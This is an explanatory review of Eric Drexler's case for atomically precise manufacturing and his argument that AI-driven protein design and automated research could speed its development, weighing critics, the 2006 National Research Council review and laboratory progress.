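# Eric Drexler on AI, Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Their Strategic Consequences

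## What atomically precise manufacturing is, and how Drexler came to AI

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for making products, including large ones, from parts in which every atom is placed by design. Eric Drexler proposed it in the 1980s. He now argues that AI has reopened the path to APM by removing an old obstacle, the difficulty of designing proteins, and that AI will determine how quickly the remaining steps happen. He says his conclusions about strategy do not depend on APM, because more ordinary AI-driven advances support the same conclusions.

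The manufacturing idea is much older than the argument about AI. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could build smaller machines, which could build smaller ones still, down toward the scale of molecules. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed starting with molecules and building up. Living cells already run on molecular machines, so engineers could design new proteins, assemble machines from them, and use those machines to build a second generation out of tougher material. *Engines of Creation* (1986) took the idea to general readers. *Nanosystems* (1992) made the technical case, working up from scaling laws and thermal error through bearings, gears and motors to a complete factory. *Radical Abundance* (2013) returned to the subject for a wide audience. Drexler then wrote a long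 report on AI for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2019, and a series of essays, *AI Prospects*, on what advanced AI means for technology and security.

### How it would work

Chemists mostly make molecules by mixing ingredients in a solution and letting them collide at random. This also causes unwanted reactions, which become a bigger problem as the product gets larger. In *The Future of Nanotechnology*, Drexler proposes holding the molecules instead and bringing them together at a chosen place and time.

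In a mature system, a nanoscale device would bind a small reactive molecule from a feedstock of cheap compounds of common elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon. Machinery would carry the molecule to the unfinished part and position it to within about 0.1 nanometres. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms sit roughly 0.15 nanometres apart.) The molecule would react with the site in front of it, because the machinery would keep it away from every other site where it could react. The device would then withdraw, and another molecule would arrive for the next site. Many such steps would produce a small component. Larger machines would press components together so that their surfaces bond, still larger machines would join the results, and so on until the product was big enough to pick up. Drexler calls this staged joining convergent assembly.

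Cells already do the first half of this. A ribosome, the machine in every cell that makes proteins, takes amino acids one at a time from carrier molecules and bonds them in the order a genetic message specifies. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler cites the ribosome as a demonstration of each basic operation, though in a setting very unlike a factory.

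Heat is the obvious worry, because it makes everything at this scale jitter. The typical size of the jitter is √(k_BT/k_s), where k_BT is the thermal energy and k_s is the stiffness of whatever holds the molecule. For a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre at room temperature, that is 0.014 nanometres. Drexler takes 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance, about ten times as much. Pushing the machinery that far out of line takes more than 50 times the thermal energy, which happens so rarely that he thinks designers could keep errors to around one in 10¹⁵ operations. Because this result depends on stiffness, his mature designs use diamond-like solids, and proteins, which are floppy, appear only at the beginning of the development path.

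In Drexler's scheme, each part arrives already attached to a handle, and a chemical reaction transfers it to the workpiece, typically a few atoms at a time. Critics have often taken him to be proposing tiny fingers that would pick up single atoms and set them down. Drexler rejects this reading and has written that picking up atoms one by one was not the idea even at the start. His early prose did leave room for the misreading, though. The assembler in *Engines* moves pieces into place "atom by atom (or group by group)", in a passage reproduced in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

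Laboratories can now do the chemistry on a very small scale. Future Timeline (2026) reports that Megan Cowie and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies used mechanical positioning to put two-carbon units on prepared sites. One of their patterns, an X, has nine units, or eighteen carbon atoms.

APM also has little to do with most of what is now called nanotechnology. That word usually covers fine powders, coatings, new materials and very small electronic devices. Their makers control size and average composition, and even the finest commercial microchip is grossly irregular at the atomic scale.

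### Why small machines would be fast

The economic promise of APM comes from a scaling law. If a machine's parts move at a fixed speed, its operating frequency is proportional to 1/L, where L is the machine's length. Suppose a robot arm one metre long completes one cycle a second. If the arm were shrunk by a factor of ten million, to 100 nanometres, and its tip moved at the same speed, it would complete ten million cycles a second because the tip would have a ten-millionth of the distance to cover.

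Output per kilogram rises in proportion to operating frequency. Small and large arms handle parts in proportion to their own size, so each moves the same fraction of its weight per cycle. Because the small arm cycles ten million times as often, a kilogram of small arms would process ten million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones. Drexler uses a factor of about a million when he compares nanoscale machinery with conventional machinery. High frequency does not require fast motion. An arm 100 nanometres long moving at 10 centimetres a second, slower than many factory robots, completes a million cycles every second.

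Only the smallest machines get the full advantage. The last stages of assembly use large machines to handle large pieces, and these are as slow as any other large machines. Drexler therefore estimates that a complete system would produce goods, by mass, at about the same rate as final assembly in an ordinary factory, but would go all the way from raw molecules to finished goods at that rate.

A single device would be too slow to be useful. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, calculates that at a million operations a second it would need 10¹⁸ seconds, or about thirty billion years, to place the 10²⁴ atoms in an object weighing a few tens of grams. Atomically precise manufacturing therefore depends on running enormous numbers of devices in parallel and combining what they make.

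*Nanosystems* has a design for doing so. Its first page lists more than a million operations per device per second, and a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. In the book's faster worked example, as Freitas and Merkle summarise it, a system weighing about a kilogram takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes a product of about the same mass, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. The system has ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the last. The early stages use mills, fixed mechanisms that each repeat one operation, to make blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then assemble the blocks. The system gives off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, as much as a small electric heater. If it could make all of its own parts, it could also copy itself in about an hour, and a kilogram of machinery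 could become a tonne in ten hours, given enough feedstock, power and cooling.

In January 2015 Drexler gave a rougher and bolder estimate to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was looking into APM and published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). Parts spaced a nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres a second go past at 100 million a second. He cut that figure a hundredfold, to a million, to allow for the larger machinery and other overheads, and concluded that a nanofactory could make the parts for another one a metre in size in about 1,000 seconds. This is at least consistent with his 1981 paper, which estimated that a cube 100 nanometres on a side holds some 10⁸ atoms. A device of that size adding a million atoms a second would process its own weight in 100 seconds, leaving a tenfold margin for everything else.

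These figures are calculations about machines that nobody has built. Drexler chose stiff, simple structures because physicists can model them with some confidence, although they are among the hardest things for a chemist to make. He meant the results as lower limits on performance. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic and finds the mathematics good enough to be interesting, leaves the kilogram-an-hour figure "in a state of limbo", because nobody is anywhere near convergent assembly and because further study of nanomechanical computers turned up more sources of friction than Drexler had counted. He also objects to applying the rule of constant speed at sizes where materials behave in unfamiliar ways. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), also a sympathetic work, found that earlier schemes for combining many small devices, including Drexler's, were not detailed enough to show how difficult they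 would be in practice. The scaling law is simple and hard to fault as geometry, but whether real devices can follow it despite surface forces and Brownian motion, the constant random jostling of small objects, has long been disputed.

### From assemblers to factories

People in that dispute have often confused two proposals. *Engines of Creation* proposed the assembler, a free-standing box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. It would follow instructions on a tape and could build copies of itself, and a large enough population of assemblers could build almost anything. The same book described the possibility of "grey goo", in which runaway replicators consume the living world, and people associated the phrase with Drexler for decades.

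*Nanosystems* describes a factory of specialised machines, fixed in place and fed with prepared materials. No single machine can copy itself, but together they can make every part the factory contains, so the factory can grow or build another factory. Freitas and Merkle record that in 1991, before the book came out, Drexler was already describing pure replicators as "useful as thought experiments" and specialised equipment as more efficient in practice.

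The two books also differ in their standard of proof, as Drexler emphasized to Open Philanthropy. *Engines* explored the outer limit of what manufacturing might one day do, with a correspondingly loose standard of evidence. *Nanosystems* made a more modest case with stronger support, involving fewer input materials and a narrower range of products. Drexler conceded that he had used "universal assembler" as a section heading in *Engines*, but said that he never meant a device able to make any possible object, and that critics such as the chemist Richard Smalley had attacked a stronger claim than the one he made. He also said that grey goo has nothing to do with factory machinery, which could produce something dangerous only if someone set out to make it. This answers the fear of an accident, but not the concern about how quickly someone could deliberately expand production with a factory that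 can copy itself in an hour.

In the same conversation, Drexler said he would begin with something like a 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in water. Stepper motors, controlled by light signals from outside, would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The device would be too soft to place small molecules to within 0.1 nanometres. Instead, the head would strip a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a building block drifting in the solution would attach there. Drexler (2015) described the same approach in *Molecular Additive Manufacturing*, a talk to the US Department of Energy that August, with positioned tools selecting the site and the solution delivering the material. Printers of this kind would build better ones out of stiffer materials. Mechanical transport would gradually replace delivery through the liquid, leading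 eventually to dry factories working with hard solids.

Design is the main difficulty at the soft end, where fabrication is fairly easy because chemists can already synthesise long molecules that assemble themselves. At the hard end, design is simple but fabrication is not yet possible. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised effort might produce one in that time. Those ten years have passed without one. His argument that AI changes the outlook starts with proteins, at the soft end.

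### From factories to AI services

In 2015 Drexler thought that APM might speed up AI by cutting the power needed for a given computation roughly a millionfold. He now argues that AI would speed up APM, drawing on an account of AI that he published in 2019.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, bases his model of advanced AI on what developers actually produce, which he calls AI services. These are systems that perform bounded tasks for users, such as translating a text. He contrasts this with the common picture of a single mind that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself until it outstrips everyone. Developing AI also consists of tasks that AI can take over, so advances in AI can speed up further advances across many separate tools and teams, without requiring a single self-improving system. With enough progress, the available services would cover almost any task, including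 developing new services. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It includes agents as one kind of product, but progress does not depend on them.

Drexler acknowledges that the model is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. It doesn't rule out someone building a dangerous agent, and he warns that advanced services could make that easier and give bad actors new powers. The reasoning resembles that of *Nanosystems*, where specialised machines together do what none of them can do alone, including making more machines. It also applies directly to manufacturing, because designing a protein, simulating a reaction and checking a component are all bounded tasks that separate AI services could perform. Better methods of developing AI would improve every one of those services. On this view, molecular engineers could gain a great deal from AI well before anyone builds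 a machine that can do everything.

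## Drexler's case that AI speeds up molecular engineering

Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, argued that AI had cleared the way to APM. He emailed the essay to subscribers on 31 March 2024 and later revised it as *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. It is short and depends on work he had published up to 43 years earlier. The full argument has four premises:

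1. Engineers who can design proteins can build molecular machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision, and can use that machinery to build better machinery. (Drexler's 1981 paper.)
2. Protein design proved very difficult, and this held up progress for forty years. (The 2024 essay.)
3. Deep learning has removed the obstacle. (The 2024 essay, and another from January 2025.)
4. Design will also limit the later generations of materials and devices, and AI will set the pace there too. (The 2024 essay.)

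If all four premises are true, the arrival of APM depends mostly on how good AI becomes at design. The third has the best evidence. The fourth, which Drexler covers in one sentence, matters most for the future.

### The protein route

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In 1981 chemists could not predict a natural protein's shape from its sequence, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler replied that engineers had an easier job than scientists. Natural proteins are hard to predict because evolution does not select for predictability, and mutations accumulate until the fold is only just stable enough to work. An engineer can add stabilising features on purpose and discard any design whose behaviour is unclear.

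Engineers also have many sequences to choose from. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, that would still leave 10⁶⁰⁰.

Drexler then listed machine parts that living things already contain. Bacteria have rotary motors, collagen works as a cable, and the binding sites of enzymes work as clamps. Machines made of such parts could build the tougher second generation, which, unlike proteins, would not need water or moderate temperatures. He thought that anyone who denied this could work would have to believe that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that nobody could make complex machines out of proteins, or that protein machines could not build their successors. His fallback for the first problem was to find another chain molecule that folds more predictably. He also warned twice that it would be foolish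 to play down the time and effort involved.

Drexler's earlier writing weakens the second premise, that protein design held up progress. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) wrote that designing and making a new protein now took only weeks, and that researchers could design and make a million-atom DNA structure in a working day. He thought these advances had already "opened the door" to the path he wanted. He blamed much of the delay on politics, because the people running US nanotechnology programmes had treated molecular manufacturing as taboo after public alarm about runaway "nanobots".

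Protein design was a real obstacle, but by Drexler's own account there were others, and he had declared the path to molecular engineering open once before. His earlier and later accounts are compatible, because making some new protein is much easier than making one that does an intricate job. Still, the earlier announcement is a reason to be careful with the word "unblocked".

### What deep learning changed

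The third premise rests on two kinds of AI system. Structure-prediction systems start with an amino-acid sequence and estimate where the atoms will be once the chain has folded. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known example, was trained on protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades.

Generative protein design works in reverse, starting from a shape or function that the designer specifies, such as binding a certain molecule. A diffusion model starts with a random arrangement of points and removes the randomness in small steps until it reaches a plausible protein backbone. Another program then generates a sequence that should fold into that backbone, and a structure predictor checks the sequence before anyone makes the protein.

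As evidence, Drexler quotes Rohith Krishna and colleagues, who wrote in *Generalized biomolecular modeling and design with RoseTTAFold All-Atom* (2024) that deep learning had "revolutionized" protein structure prediction and design. Their system also models the other molecules that proteins bind. This is useful for Drexler's purposes because a molecular tool that does chemistry often needs a metal ion or another non-protein part where the reaction happens, as many enzymes do.

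Drexler's 1981 forecast was right about the goal but partly wrong about how designers would reach it. He expected them to rely on better simulations of proteins in water and to choose proteins that were easy to understand. AI instead learned patterns in how proteins fold from a large collection of examples, including the harder natural proteins he had advised engineers to avoid.

### After proteins

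Drexler says the chain of developments "remains long", running from engineering whole systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, which fits poorly with his 2015 remark to Open Philanthropy that hard solids are the easy part to design.

The two can be reconciled, because a single diamond-like bearing may be easy to design, while a factory contains a vast number of parts that have to work together. The intermediate generations of machines pose another problem, because the previous, cruder machines have to be able to build each new one. Finding such a machine requires a search among possible designs, which AI may be good at. Drexler does not make this argument explicitly, and fabrication could still be slower than design.

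AlphaFold's success may also be hard to repeat, because there is no comparable collection of examples for materials that nobody has made. Drexler would probably answer that stiff solids need fewer examples because physicists can calculate how they behave. In the revised essay he says that molecular dynamics software, which uses the forces between atoms to compute how they move, can easily model the machinery he has in mind.

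### Automated engineering in 1986

Drexler connected AI with molecular engineering long before deep learning. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he distinguished "social AI", which deals with people, from "technical AI", which deals with the physical world. He thought technical AI would matter more to the technology race and might come sooner, since an engineering system would not have to pass for a human.

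His main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that used rules of thumb to invent designs and revised those rules as well. Lenat had it design fleets for a futuristic naval war game. The fleets looked odd to other players but won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited about 60 per cent of the result to himself and 40 per cent to the program. Drexler expected engineers to work with their machines in much this way, setting goals and choosing among proposals, until the machines could produce bold designs without help. He predicted that such systems would "invent molecular machines", which would bring the first assembler sooner and make the advance that followed it larger.

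Part of that advance would come from what he called design-ahead, in which engineers design and simulate a machine before anyone can build it. If they did this for years, they would have many finished designs ready when the first assembler worked, and new hardware could appear suddenly.

He also expected assemblers to improve AI. He described a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, packed with circuits and running a million times faster than a brain. It would use 15 megawatts of power and do a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds. The arithmetic is correct, since a year of eight-hour days is about ten million seconds. He thought that with such machines doing the design, many technologies would make a "great upward leap" to the limits of physical law and then stop.

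Drexler considered the objection that experiments would slow AI-driven molecular engineering. He answered that precisely made parts would behave predictably, so engineers would need fewer experiments, and that nanomachines could build apparatus in minutes and run a million experiments at once. This answer assumes that assemblers already exist, so it doesn't address the years of laboratory work needed to get the first one.

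Drexler thought engineers could be confident of building assemblers through protein design, but he wrote that genuine machine intelligence would need new science and so lay "beyond firm projection". AI has since advanced much faster than work on assemblers.

### Automating research

Drexler gives a more general account of AI-driven progress in his 2019 report. He assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. Since the parts of AI research that haven't been automated yet are human tasks, he concludes that AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

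Drexler could already point to researchers who were using programs to search for better network architectures, settings and training algorithms. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and he expected that to continue for some time. But he thought it was a mistake to wait for full automation, because even narrow tools let researchers test and combine their ideas sooner.

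The 2019 argument is about automating research in general and is not a case for APM. Drexler connects the two in a January 2025 essay, where he calls research and development a bottleneck for every field and concludes that easing it would shorten the timeline of every technology, which would include molecular engineering.

The 2019 argument is valid, but anyone who accepts its first assumption, that AI will speed up every human task, has in effect already accepted its conclusion. The argument is also harder to apply to molecular engineering, because some research time is not spent on human tasks. While a chemist waits for bacteria to grow, for example, there is no task that AI could do faster.

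### From a design to a working part

Drexler argues that AI improves what he calls general implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. *The Platform* describes what AI could do at each of these five stages. He uses "AI can" to mean what AI will eventually be able to do, so he gives no dates.

The molecular printer Drexler proposed in 2015 offers a good example of an APM part, though he does not work through one himself. The printer's moving head needs a tip to strip a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on the workpiece, and that tip could be a protein.

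Design means generating alternatives and comparing them. Engineers would start with a rough aim, and an AI system would help them specify which group the tip removes, how firmly it keeps its position, and how it attaches to the head. Generative models would propose thousands of candidates, and other programs would rank them. All this happens on computers, so it could become very fast.

**Development** is repeated testing and improvement, and the physical work limits its speed. Someone has to obtain DNA for the chosen sequences, get cells to make the proteins, purify them, and test whether they fold and remove the right group. One round can easily take weeks. AI could choose more informative tests, run laboratory robots and try many candidates in parallel, but the cells would still need time to grow.

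The total time is roughly N × (d + t), where N is the number of rounds, d is the design time per round and t is the time to make and test the part. Suppose a tip needs ten rounds, each with four weeks of design and four of making and testing, for a total of 80 weeks. Instant design would cut the total to 40 weeks. If the designs were also good enough to need only two rounds, it would fall to eight. AI would therefore help most by reducing the number of rounds. Drexler has long favoured designs with wide safety margins, partly so that they will work the first time anyone builds them.

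**Production** would be easy in one respect, because cells can make enormous numbers of identical proteins. Attaching each tip to a head the right way round would be harder, and engineers would have to measure how many finished heads worked. Drexler expects AI to design specialised production machines as well as run robots. He mentions an existing type of assembly machine that can make only one product, but can make more than 300 million copies of it a year, about ten a second. Someone would have to design, build and test such a machine before it could make any printer heads.

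Deployment covers distribution, installation and use. AI could arrange most of the shipping and setup and explain the printer to its users in conversation, but someone would still have to test whether the tips survived the journey and worked in another laboratory.

**Adaptation** means changing the system in response to experience. Some tips might clog, or stop working after a few thousand operations. AI could monitor the printers, detect the pattern and start a new round of design. Running many printers at once would expose rare faults quickly, but it would not expose slow ageing any sooner.

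### Going around bottlenecks

In *The Bypass Principle*, a January 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, Drexler answers objections about bottlenecks. He argues that people overestimate obstacles because they are concrete and visible, while the ways around them are not. AI may never do everything a programmer does, for example, but it can take over one subtask after another until the work is organised differently. If a company is too rigid to change, a competitor built around AI can replace it and sell the same product to the same customers.

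Protein design is Drexler's "potentially pivotal example", and it is a good one. For decades the obvious obstacle was that nobody could simulate protein folding well enough. Deep learning got around this obstacle without anyone solving the simulation problem.

He also cites a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which researchers worked with an OpenAI model for several days on problems including fusion energy and materials discovery. They reported "good to excellent" gains in productivity. This is fairly weak evidence because the participants judged their own productivity.

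Drexler adds that AI does not have to bypass human work completely. A production system that is 90 per cent automated could multiply human effort about tenfold, because people would do only the remaining tenth. This calculation is right for labour, but not necessarily for calendar time. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, automating everything else can at most double its speed.

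The principle is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular obstacle will stop AI. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will get past that obstacle, since a bypass is usually obvious only afterwards. It is also more convincing when the obstacle is a rigid company or slow paperwork than when it is the need for experiments. Better predictions can reduce the number of experiments, but engineers building a new kind of machine will still have to test whether it works.

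### How much weight Drexler gives APM

Drexler argues that the path to APM is open, but he tells readers they can mostly leave APM out of their thinking. APM would expand general implementation capacity, but so would ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research. He writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary" and calls the essay a "heads-up, not headline news".

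Both of those statements appear in the original and in the revision. The note at the top of the essay changed:

| Point | Original, March 2024 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What readers can do with the prospects he describes | They "can be ignored" for "most practical purposes" | They "can largely be set aside" for "present purposes" |
| What can support his wider argument in their place | "other, more mundane AI-enabled advances" | "other AI-enabled physical capabilities" |
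| Status of the essay | "a heads-up, not a key argument" | "an important heads-up, not a key argument (for now)" |

The changes are small and leave his ranking the same, but they all give APM a little more weight. "Ignored" sounds permanent, whereas "for now" allows for APM to become a key argument later. He also changed "transformative nanotechnologies" to "advanced generative nanotechnologies".

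*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles Drexler wrote over two years, mentions APM only in its footnotes. He writes there that APM could change manufacturing as deeply as digital circuits changed computing. He describes it as "outside current credibility" but realistic according to physical analysis, for which he cites a 2006 review by a US National Academy of Sciences committee. He believes in APM but keeps it at the edge of his argument because an argument about AI that began with nanofactories would lose many readers at once.

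Drexler still works on APM, though. In 2024 he launched MSEP, free and open-source software for designing atomically precise machines. Its developers include people who have designed games professionally, and he hopes to make it enjoyable enough to use for fun. Volunteers would build a shared library of components, which someone might eventually assemble into a detailed design for a whole factory. Critics would then have to argue with chemists about how well the design would work, rather than simply call the idea impossible.

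This is another example of design-ahead, this time by volunteers. When MSEP launched, it could model diamond-like machinery, which nobody yet has the tools to build. It did not support proteins or DNA, the materials that engineers can already make and for which AI has helped most.

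## Is the path open, and how fast could AI move along it?

Someone could accept that physics allows APM but doubt that engineers can reach it from proteins, or accept both and still expect the work to take a century. AI can't change what physics allows, but it can help engineers find a route and follow it faster. How much faster depends on how much of the work happens in a laboratory.

### Does physics allow it?

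The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build atomically precise products, but not that they can do it quickly and cheaply in hard materials. Nothing in nature resembles the factory in *Nanosystems*, where the machinery would work in a vacuum. Even if such a factory worked, frequent breakdowns or high maintenance costs might keep it from competing with ordinary industry.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, made the best-known case against APM in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Rintamaki summarises his two objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that a controlled reaction involves ten or so atoms, and a device would not have room to handle them all. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to whatever was holding it. Drexler replied that about three atoms would be enough, and that experimenters had already put single atoms where they wanted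 them. The dispute ended in 2003 with an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Drexler had the better of the argument. A tool can release a molecule if the molecule bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, and chemists can choose tools with that in mind. Stickiness is still a practical problem, because engineers have to find a suitable tool for every reaction, and so far they have very few. Rintamaki also thinks Drexler won, but GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by a charity evaluator, drew on interviews with Drexler and four other specialists, none of whom called the exchange conclusive.

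### What the 2006 review said

Drexler refers readers to an official committee's review of his analysis. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he calls the committee's recommendations "favorable" and says they went against the federal science politics of the time.

The review itself is more mixed. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together through random motion, could be used to make materials and devices. The committee answered yes, at least for products of moderate complexity. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It covered this in a few pages of the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a report on US nanotechnology.

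The committee agreed that Drexler's arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and didn't point to a specific mistake in them. But it found the proposal hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of the proposed systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it said the same about the best research path.

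*Nanosystems* makes numerical claims about nearly all of these, so the committee accepted the kind of reasoning Drexler used without accepting his numbers. Its recommendation to fund researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory can fairly be called favorable, but that word is too strong for its view of whether the factory would work. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* also put the recommendation in its headline, although the summary it quoted described the reliability of such systems as "very difficult" to predict. GiveWell read the review as inconclusive, which seems right.

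Error rates show how much depends on the missing experiments. If a factory built devices of 10⁸ atoms by placing one atom at a time, Drexler's estimate of one error in 10¹⁵ operations would mean that about one device in ten million had an atom out of place. At one error in a million, each device would have about a hundred misplaced atoms. A ribosome's error rate is much higher than either, at roughly one wrong amino acid in several thousand.

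The committee did support the principle behind Drexler's lower figure. It explained that errors add up in simple self-assembly, so above some level of complexity almost every product is defective. Manufacturers can avoid this by restricting how the parts move, as mechanically guided chemistry does, and by removing faulty parts between stages. An error rate far below the ribosome's is therefore plausible, but only an experiment can show whether it would be low enough.

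The committee placed Drexler's work in a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis". Its other examples were Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, which engineers eventually built, and the space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit that nobody has built.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work. GiveWell found that the Society had little basis for this verdict. Its two pages on the subject cited the Smalley correspondence, one paper Drexler had co-written and a Harvard chemist's opinion. The Society also seemed to be discussing the free-roaming assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, not the factory.

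### From proteins to hard machines

Even if the factory is physically possible, someone must first build the machines that would make it. The National Research Council noted that modelling a structure can show that it would be stable, but not how to make it.

AI has helped most at the start of the protein route. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used a diffusion model to design serine hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split certain chemical bonds. The designers specified the few chemical groups that carry out the reaction and generated new proteins around them. Crystal structures of the enzymes matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres on average. In at least some cases, therefore, an engineer can choose a reaction and get a new protein that performs it.

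That figure measures how closely the protein's average shape matches the plan. It is similar to the precision that APM requires, but a positioning tool would also have to hold a molecule still against thermal motion. The enzyme doesn't position anything on a workpiece either, because its target molecules drift in from the solution, as in ordinary chemistry.

Drexler's next step is the molecular printer, some parts of which have precedents. The National Research Council described a natural rotary motor that engineers had fitted with a chemical switch, so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. But nobody has shown such a printer making a useful part to order, let alone a better printer.

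The later move from soft machines to hard ones may be the weakest part of the route. Richard Jones, then a physicist at the University of Sheffield, told GiveWell that he doubted it could be done, although he preferred the soft route as a starting point. One reason for doubt is that a protein machine can't simply start making diamond. Most proteins need water to keep their shape and function, but the chemistry for building diamond-like solids uses molecules so reactive that water would ruin them.

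Drexler's answer is to go through several intermediate materials, and two examples give reason to take this seriously. Shellfish use proteins to direct the growth of hard minerals in water, although they don't control every atom. Chemists have made short chains of linked amino-acid units that hold a fixed shape without having to fold. The National Research Council thought these chains should help build precise three-dimensional objects, and they could be an early step away from floppy proteins. But Drexler doesn't have a complete sequence of such steps, and until someone finds one, the route remains speculative.

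### Starting at the hard end

Some researchers would avoid the transition by starting with hard materials. They use scanning probe microscopes, which move an extremely sharp tip over a surface and can push, pick up or deposit atoms. When GiveWell interviewed Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, he was more enthusiastic about this approach than about proteins, though he thought it would work only for a limited range of materials.

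Rintamaki divides the hard route into five steps: causing a reaction by mechanical positioning, building a three-dimensional structure that way, building a motor, building an assembler, and making an object large enough to see.

Experimenters have clearly taken the first step. In 1990 Don Eigler's team spelled out "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at four degrees above absolute zero. The placement was precise but involved little chemistry, because xenon barely bonds to anything. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical contact to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put others back, at about −195 °C. Rintamaki regards this as one of the most important experiments in the history of APM, because silicon forms strong bonds.

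Others combined positioning with ordinary chemistry. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from a probe tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The exposed sites could then react while the remaining hydrogen protected the rest of the surface. By 2004 researchers in Australia had used this method to put individual phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. Drexler's printer would work in a similar way.

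The newest result is the 2026 carbon work at CBN Nano Technologies. A 2008 theoretical study had proposed a set of tips for building diamond, and Rintamaki wrote in 2024 that no published experiment had directly followed up on it. The CBN patterns show that a positioned tool can repeatedly put carbon where a designer wants it. But they are flat and tiny, and a cube 100 nanometres across would need millions of times as many atoms.

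The later steps look much harder. Nobody has built a motor by mechanical positioning. The robotic arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Rintamaki thinks engineers don't understand the design well enough to make it a good first assembler. He also suspected that such an arm would be no faster than a microscope tip. Mark Friedenbach, whose comments appear in the review, objected that microscopes are slow because large parts move the tip, and a nanoscale arm wouldn't have those parts. His argument fits the scaling law and is probably right, but the extra speed would help only after someone had built the arm. Rintamaki has read Drexler's calculations but says he will stay sceptical about making objects large enough to see until he sees one.

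### How much time could AI save?

The case for a rapid advance begins with simulation. Drexler's confidence in molecular dynamics software is reasonable for bearings and gears, whose atoms stay bonded to the same neighbours. It is less reasonable for the reactions that would build them, because standard molecular dynamics treats chemical bonds as fixed. Chemists usually need quantum-mechanical calculations to follow a bond as it breaks, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of atoms.

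AI models trained on the results of quantum calculations can estimate the forces between atoms with far less computation than the calculations themselves. Engineers could use these models to screen many possible tools and reactions before trying any. The estimates become less reliable when a reaction is unlike anything in the training data, as many of the reactions that APM needs are.

The deeper limit is that each generation of tools has to build the next. Suppose the path has five generations, and engineers need at least two years to build each set of tools and get it working. The path would then take at least ten years, even if all the design work were instantaneous. AI systems could design the third generation while chemists were still building the first, but they couldn't test the design until someone had made the second. More laboratories would help within a generation by trying many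 versions at once, but they wouldn't let engineers skip a generation.

Drexler reasonably replies that the generations should get shorter. In the 2015 talk to the US Department of Energy, he said that programmable positioning could allow "fast experimental cycle times". A chemist with a molecular printer could make and test a new part without working out a new synthesis for it. If the later generations took two months each instead of two years, all five would take less than three years. The slowest stretch, and the one that matters most for predicting the next ten years, would then be the one before the first good printer, when engineers still have to rely on ordinary laboratory methods.

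A lack of funding could slow progress as much as the difficulty of the chemistry. Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement about feasibility and development paths was holding the field back. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, though he estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field significantly larger. If Drexler is right, AI could speed up progress simply by producing designs detailed enough to persuade funders, but if Jones is right, much of the scientific difficulty would remain even with better designs. Both could be partly right. Drug companies will pay for better protein design regardless of any demand for nanofactories, but there is no comparable market yet for the moving head of a molecular printer.

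For comparison, the National Research Council projected that chipmakers would reach atomic dimensions without a breakthrough of this kind in about 40 years, or around 2046, if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving about every five years. The committee warned that nobody could predict the actual course. Such a process would also fall well short of APM, because it would pattern surfaces rather than build solid objects atom by atom.

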